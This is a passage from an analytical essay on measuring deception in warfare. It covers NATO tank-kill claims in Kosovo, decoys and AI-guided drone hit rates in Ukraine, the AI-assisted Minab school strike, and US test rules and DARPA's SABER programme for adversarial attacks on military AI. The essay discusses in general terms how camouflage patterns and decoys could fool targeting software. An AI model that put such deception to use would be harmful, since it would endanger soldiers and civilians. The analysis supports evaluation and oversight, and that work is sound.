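| What the investigators concluded | Claimed tank hits |
|---|---|
| They found a wreck | 26 |
| Other sources supported the claim | 67 |
| The claim duplicated another | 19 |
| They could not confirm it | 60 |
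| The target was a decoy | 9 |

The first two rows make up NATO's official figure of 93. Newsweek reported 14, a figure from the draft report of a team that had searched the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) explains part of the difference. The searchers found 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. They also arrived four weeks to three months after the strikes, so the Serbs had time to remove anything they could repair.

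*Disjointed War*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, gives reasons to doubt that the Serbs removed many wrecks. The searchers found no drag marks, the Serbs had few vehicles that could move a tank, and moving one would have exposed them to further attack. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations showed 1,025 tanks before the war and 1,016 afterwards, a drop of nine. The searchers found 14 destroyed tanks, so the declared drop is too small unless Yugoslavia had acquired a few more in the meantime. But if NATO had destroyed anything like 93, Yugoslavia would have had to hide the loss of more than 80 tanks from countries with a right to inspect.

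NATO's definition of a "successful strike" may explain much of the gap. It required only that an aircraft had dropped a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target, with a second source to support it, so the count could include tanks that drove away afterwards.

John Barry, one of the Newsweek writers, added in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that NATO had used 956 munitions against tanks, only 40 of them precision-guided. Readers can use this count to calculate a ratio like missiles per kill.

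| What counts as a kill | Number | Munitions per kill |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' claims | 181 | 5.3 |
| NATO's successful strikes | 93 | 10 |
| Wrecks of tanks and self-propelled guns | 26 | 37 |
| Wrecks of tanks alone | 14 | 68 |

The thirteenfold range comes entirely from the definition of a kill. By NATO's figures, decoys account for little of it, since they make up only nine of the claims, or 5 per cent. The press gave decoys a much larger role in 1999. Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* quoted a former NATO commander as saying that the alliance had hit "a lot of dummy and deception targets". NATO's figures and the commander's account could both be true, because a bomb leaves little of a wooden tank to find a month later. If all 60 unconfirmed claims were also attacks on decoys, the decoys' share would be 38 per cent, but some were surely misses, or attacks on cars and lorries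 that the pilots took for armour.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Nobody has been able to make a similar search in Ukraine, where most figures come from one of the armies or from companies that supply them. In 2022, an unnamed Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks (The Kyiv Independent, 2022). Metinvest, a Ukrainian company that makes decoys, said Russia had destroyed hundreds of them, according to Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons*. The company treats each loss as a success, which is reasonable if the Russians used a missile on the decoy, but less so if a stray shell or a cheap drone hit it.

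Russian claims offer a rough check. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Ukrainian Patriot systems by May 2025 and up to five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. The institute attributes the discrepancy to the decoys, which look real enough in low-resolution drone video. The decoys probably contributed, but the claims could also be inflated for other reasons. For example, a Patriot battery has several launchers, so an officer who counts each launcher as a "system" could honestly reach ten without hitting any decoys.

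Russia also uses decoys in the air. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones. The other 2,066, or 40 per cent, were decoys meant to make Ukraine's air defences waste ammunition. If the defenders shot down the same share of each, two in five of their kills were decoys, and they used two-thirds more ammunition per strike drone destroyed than per kill overall.

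None of these figures measures the deception of an AI system. In every case a person may have chosen the target, with or without help from software. Reports from late 2026 mention AI, but they describe what Russia is trying, not how often it works. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports mannequins in Russian trenches, which an AI system could mistake for soldiers. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China is supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable decoys to attract Ukrainian drones. In December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy launchers left in plain view near much better concealed real ones. These could fool a human operator as easily as software, perhaps more easily, since a person who has found one launcher may stop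 looking.

### Drones launched per hit

Figures on Ukraine's drones seem to directly measure AI's effect on the battlefield. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot in the last stretch of flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers. Software that can follow the target without the link should therefore raise the share of drones that hit.

The best-known estimate comes from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS in March 2025, which puts the drone success rate at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Breaking Defense summarised this as a three- or four-fold gain, but the ranges allow anything from 3.5 to eight. The starting point is also uncertain. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of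 manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. From that starting point, a rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be only a 1.4- to 2.7-fold gain.

Manufacturers' claims are similar to CSIS's higher range. According to DroneXL (2026), the Bumblebee's hit rate of over 70 per cent comes from a sales pamphlet, which also mentions more than 1,000 combat flights. If the rate covers all of those flights, chance would shift it by only about three percentage points either way, so the main doubt is about what the maker counted as an attempt and as a hit. Euromaidan Press (2025) relayed developers' claims of 80 per cent for other AI drones, along with mixed reviews from commanders at the front and a judgement that human pilots were still better.

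A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones credited the Hornet, which attacks supply convoys behind the front, with a success rate above 80 per cent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. That estimate is probably too high, even though the channel had no reason to advertise a Ukrainian product, because Russians on a supply road see the Hornets that arrive and may never hear of those that crashed on the way.

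Long-range drones do far worse. The Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, found that about 10 per cent of Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Success rates also change over time. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported that Fire Point, which makes the FP-1 drone, thought the drone's success rate was recovering from a long and steep decline.

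| Drones | Source of the figure | Success rate | Drones per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without autonomous navigation | CSIS | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| With autonomous navigation | CSIS | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |
| Manually controlled, 2024 | Unnamed Ukrainian official | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Bumblebee | Manufacturer | over 70% | under 1.4 |
| Hornet | Russian Telegram channel | over 80% | under 1.3 |
| Long-range strike drones | RUSI | about 10% | about 10 |

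AI guidance very probably helps against jamming, since the mechanism is clear and the reported gains are large. The size of the gain is much less certain, because commanders may give the newer drones to their best crews or save them for targets in the open.

Changes in other equipment can also look like an effect of AI. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. These drones have no radio signal to jam, and a human pilot can steer them all the way to the target. Suppose that cable drones hit half the time and radio drones a fifth of the time. The shift to cable would then cut the average from 3.8 drones per hit to 2.4 without any AI.

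The hit rates are also a very poor measure of deception, because a person has often chosen the target before the software takes over. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described a Russian drone that steers itself to a target the operator has picked. If the operator picks an inflatable tank, good guidance will take the drone to it. With a 70 per cent hit rate and one decoy among every five targets, only 56 per cent of drones would hit something real. The army would use 1.8 drones per real hit, but its records would show 1.4 because they would count hits on decoys.

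## What a field record of AI deception would need to contain

If inspectors could tell wrecked vehicles from wrecked decoys, they would correct the drone records. But even a corrected ratio can improve while the software gets worse at finding vehicles.

Suppose an area contains 50 real vehicles and 50 decoys. The recognition software picks all 100 as targets and every strike destroys its target, so the army uses two strikes per real vehicle destroyed. Engineers then update the software to reject more decoys. In another area with the same mix, the new version picks 40 objects, 30 of them real.

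| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Objects picked and struck | 100 | 40 |
| Real vehicles destroyed | 50 | 30 |
| Real vehicles missed | 0 | 20 |
| Strikes per vehicle | 2 | 1.3 |
| Precision | 50% | 75% |
| Recall | 100% | 60% |

Precision is the share of objects picked by the software that are real vehicles, and recall is the share of real vehicles that it picks. When every strike destroys its object, strikes per vehicle is 1 divided by precision and doesn't measure recall. The ratio improves by a third while 20 more vehicles escape, and only someone who knows how many vehicles were there can tell that more escaped. SA-2 crews could improve their ratio in much the same way by not taking poor shots.

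The update may still be worthwhile if the army has few drones. With only 40, it would destroy about 20 vehicles using the old version, if it chose among the 100 objects at random, and 30 using the new one. The old version does better only when the army has more than 60 drones.

Somebody has to search footage in which the software found nothing to measure its recall in the field. If the software marks nothing in 10,000 recordings, analysts might watch a random 500. Finding vehicles in five would suggest that about 100 of the 10,000 contain missed vehicles, although with so few finds the 95 per cent range is about 32 to 233. Good camouflage may fool the analysts too, in which case the true number is higher.

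### Seven things to record

Each entry in the table answers a fault that appeared in missiles per kill.

| What to record | The fault it answers |
|---|---|
| Every encounter, including those without a shot | Four F-105s with pods saw no missile near Hanoi on 8 October 1966, so their flight added nothing to the ratio |
| Ground truth from later inspection | North Vietnam claimed 34 or 38 B-52s in a campaign that cost the Americans 15 |
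| Software version and date | The average for 1967 hid four days in November when Fan Song radars transmitted outside the pods' band |
| Type of target and conditions | The SA-7's overall ratio of 13.5 combined helicopters at 1.8 with a Phantom at 135 |
| What the human operator did | Analysts could not ask lost crews whether they had dived or relied on their pods |
| Effort spent by both sides | Three-quarters of Air Force sorties over North Vietnam from April to October 1972 supported the attackers |
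| Time until a deception stops working after an update | Yearly ratios could not show how many weeks a retuned pod kept its advantage |

The record first needs a definition of an encounter. A sensible unit is one vehicle or decoy passing once through the sensor's view. If analysts counted video frames instead, a few slow trucks would dominate the record.

Inspectors should examine a random sample of strikes, because examining only doubtful ones would exaggerate the errors. They should judge each wreck before learning what the software concluded, and they need to arrive sooner than the investigators in Kosovo did, before anyone can move the evidence. Inspectors often cannot reach enemy territory and must rely on later photographs or captured records. If these don't settle the question, inspectors should record the answer as "unknown" so that analysts can calculate an upper and a lower limit.

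The record needs software version numbers as well as dates, because an army may fly three versions in the same week. Engineers may also retrain the software without changing anything the operator can see.

An army can count its own effort much more easily than the enemy's. Its count should include the hours operators spend checking suspected decoys, since a decoy that nobody attacks can still slow the search for real vehicles. The army will usually have only an estimate of the enemy's effort, such as the price of an inflatable tank.

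The last entry is easy to calculate wrongly. Suppose engineers release an update to defeat five camouflage patterns. Three stop working after 10, 20 and 30 days, as the update reaches more drones and the engineers correct its faults. The other two still work when the record ends on day 40. Averaging the three finished cases gives 20 days, but that leaves out the patterns that lasted longest. A better estimate divides the total number of days all five patterns worked, 140, by the three that stopped, giving about 47 days. This assumes that a working pattern is equally likely to stop working on any day. If engineers release corrections in batches, that is only roughly true.

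### The operator's part and the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, reports that at least 157 people were killed, the vast majority of them children. Reports attribute the strike to an outdated record rather than a disguise, so it is not a known case of deception. But the dispute over its cause shows why an army needs to log what its operators do.

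The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that some intelligence analysts had noticed the change, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting software, then recommended the site, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says CNN's sources blamed officials who had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts.

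These accounts could all be true, but they call for different remedies. Better recognition software would not help if it relied on the same outdated database. Updating the database would have prevented this strike, but it would not prevent a future strike in which staff dismissed a valid alert. To weigh the causes, an investigator would need the database entry from that morning, Maven's recommendation, any alert that appeared, and a record of what each person who saw it did next.

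The investigator would also need the same entries for the other targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If staff dismissed alerts on 500 of them, the alerts were probably too common to be useful, but if they dismissed only three, somebody made an unusual decision about the school.

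The Pentagon may well have these logs, but it had not released its findings by 26 November. Outsiders therefore depend on unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame the software or their colleagues. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, outsiders still don't know how much the software's recommendation influenced it. Larry Lewis, who founded a military AI research centre at the Center for Naval Analyses, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

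### Twenty drones with one weakness

Drones that carry the same software may all fail at once, and an average error rate doesn't show this. If twenty drones each fail in 5 per cent of raids, the average is the same whether they fail separately or together, but the risk to the army is very different.

| In a raid by 20 drones | They fail independently | They fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
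| Chance of no failures | 36% | 95% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | practically zero | 5% |

An army can probably absorb one failure in most raids. But an army that depends on the drones to stop an armoured attack could lose the battle if it loses all 20 at once.

Shared failure also makes a good record less reassuring. After 13 raids of 20 drones without a failure, the army has 260 successful flights. If failures are independent, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1.1 per cent. If all 20 drones fail together, it has only 13 separate trials, and at the same confidence level the failure rate could be as high as 21 per cent. Even if shared failures occurred in 5 per cent of raids, the army would see none in 13 raids about half the time.

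Most real cases lie somewhere between. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for drones that always fail together. When *n* drones fly together, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 drones and a correlation of only 0.2, that is about four.

The American pods had a similar problem in November 1967, when all aircraft with the same pod settings had the same gap in their protection. Software could spread such a gap more widely, because different manufacturers may have retrained the same public model. A useful record would therefore show which drones flew together and which model each manufacturer started from, so that analysts could estimate the correlation.

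An enemy who finds a shared weakness may also save it for an important day. In that case, a failure rate of zero on ordinary days would be a poor guide to the risk.

### Assigning countermeasures by lot

Commanders rarely hand out equipment at random. They may put patterned covers on the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, which makes the covers look less effective than they are, or give new software to their best drone crews, which makes it look more effective than it is. Nalty doubted comparisons between aircraft with and without pods because of differences like these.

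Random assignment would remove most of the confounding differences between the groups being compared. If a supply unit tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether a truck gets a patterned cover or a plain one, both groups should face similar roads, weather and drones on average. An army could also choose at random which drones run the old software and which run the new version during the same week.

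Such a trial has to be fairly large. Suppose drones attack trucks with plain covers on 10 per cent of trips and trucks with patterned covers on 5 per cent. The unit would need about 430 trips with each cover to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the trucks travelled in convoys, because one drone team might attack several trucks in the same convoy.

Mixing both kinds of cover in one convoy can also make the pattern's benefit look larger than it is. A single drone might find ten trucks, five with patterned covers and five with plain ones, and destroy a plain one. The loss rate would be one in five for plain trucks and zero for patterned ones, so the pattern would appear to give complete protection. But if all ten trucks had patterned covers, the drone might still have destroyed one. Assigning covers by lot to whole convoys would avoid this mistake,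 but the trial would take longer.

### Replaying old encounters

Engineers can use recorded sensor data to test two versions of the software on the same encounters. Suppose inspectors have confirmed a real vehicle in each of 200 recordings, and the old version finds 150 of the vehicles while the new one finds 130. If the two versions had been flown over different vehicles, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one of every 35 trials, even if the versions were equally good.

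When both versions are run on the same recordings, analysts can ignore the cases where they agree. If the old version alone found 30 vehicles and the new one alone found 10, chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 450 trials. Replay therefore gives stronger evidence from the same number of vehicles and doesn't require another flight over the enemy.

Engineers can also run each new version on recordings of an old deception to find the first version that defeats it. They would still need field data to learn when that version reached the drones.

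The recordings must include encounters in which the software detected nothing. If a drone saves video only after a detection, engineers can replay it to check whether a new version still detects the vehicles the old one found, but not whether it detects those the old one missed. Saving a few randomly chosen minutes of every flight would solve this without filling the drone's memory.

Replay is less reliable once the software controls the flight. A drone that detects a possible truck turns towards it for a better view, but the recording won't include that view if the older version flew straight on. Replay also leaves out the enemy's response. It is suited to testing what software would have noticed in a given picture, but randomized trials are better for finding out whether the change saved any trucks.

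### American test guidance

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. It covers several of the seven entries, but mainly as things to measure in tests.

| Entry | What the manual requires |
|---|---|
| Every encounter | Measures such as precision and recall, and notes of unexpected outcomes in operation |
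| Ground truth | Test data kept from the developers, but no inspection after strikes |
| Software version and date | A record of how data and models have changed |
| Target and conditions | Evidence from the full range of conditions in which the system will work |
| The operator | A strategy for evaluating people and software together |
| Effort | No measure of what either side spends on deception |
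| Time until a deception stops working | Monitoring and timely detection of changes in the incoming data, but no measure of how long a deception lasts |

Keeping test data from developers matters for replay too, because engineers who train new software on the recordings they use to judge it will get a score that is too high. The manual also calls for the independent test data to grow over time, and field recordings would be a natural source.

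The manual requires tests for evasion, meaning deliberate attempts to deceive the system, and for tampering with training data. Testers must also consider the combined results when one system contains several AI models. The manual does not address many separate drones sharing one model, so a system could meet its requirements and still have the same weakness as the 20 drones.

The manual excludes generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, until test methods for it mature. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was used with Maven to identify points of interest. This part of Maven's work would already fall outside the manual's procedures.

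The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests run while a system is still in development. Good results at that stage may not carry over to the field. The Washington research organisation CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to narrow this gap with a programme called SABER, which is assembling a team to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. The reports of striped trucks and dummy soldiers in Ukraine provide little evidence to the contrary.

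SABER's design avoids two weaknesses of the laboratory experiments with printed patches. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the attackers will receive different amounts of information about the system, so the results should show how much that information helps them. The attackers must also consider several sensors at once, because the test ground vehicle has cameras and a laser scanner, and the aircraft has ordinary and thermal cameras. A pattern that fools one sensor may not be enough.

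These tests could show which deceptions are possible, but an army would still need a field record to learn how often an enemy uses them and how soon it replaces one that fails.

### Objections to keeping the record

An enemy that obtained a list of patterns that fool an army's software would know what to paint on its own trucks. But the army can keep the record secret and still let an office outside the weapons programme check it. It can also publish results after it has retired the software, much as White later used declassified records to recalculate American losses over North Vietnam.

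That arrangement needs an office with enough staff and authority, and recent American experience is discouraging. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, July 2026) described a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that cuts to testing staff meant weapons were reaching their users with undocumented shortfalls. By the end of August, the Pentagon's operational test office had removed all public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The office that oversees responsible military use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

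The danger to soldiers is a more serious objection to drawing lots. A commander who believes that a cover protects trucks will not want to send some drivers out without it. But when there are too few covers for everyone, a lottery exposes no more drivers than any other way of choosing. The Air Force faced such a shortage of its improved pods in the autumn of 1966. The commander may also be wrong about the cover. Bold stripes, for example, would not protect a truck from enemy software that has learned to recognise them.

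A lottery is harder to defend for software that selects targets near civilians, because the people its errors endanger would not benefit from the trial. Engineers can first test that software by replay, then run the new version on drones that the old version controls and record which targets the new one would have picked.

The hardest problem is that the enemy can watch the trial. If a pattern works for six weeks once the enemy has seen it, a four-week trial uses up most of that time. An enemy who recognises the trial could also spare the patterned trucks until the army has covered its whole fleet, then attack with software that finds the pattern easily.

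Shorter trials and hidden assignments would reduce these risks. An army can also keep some patterns out of the field, though it then has no field evidence that they work. It can also test how well it replaces patterns, by recording how long each one stays effective and how quickly the next is ready. Enemy observation distorts this measurement less, because how fast the enemy learns is part of what the army wants to know.
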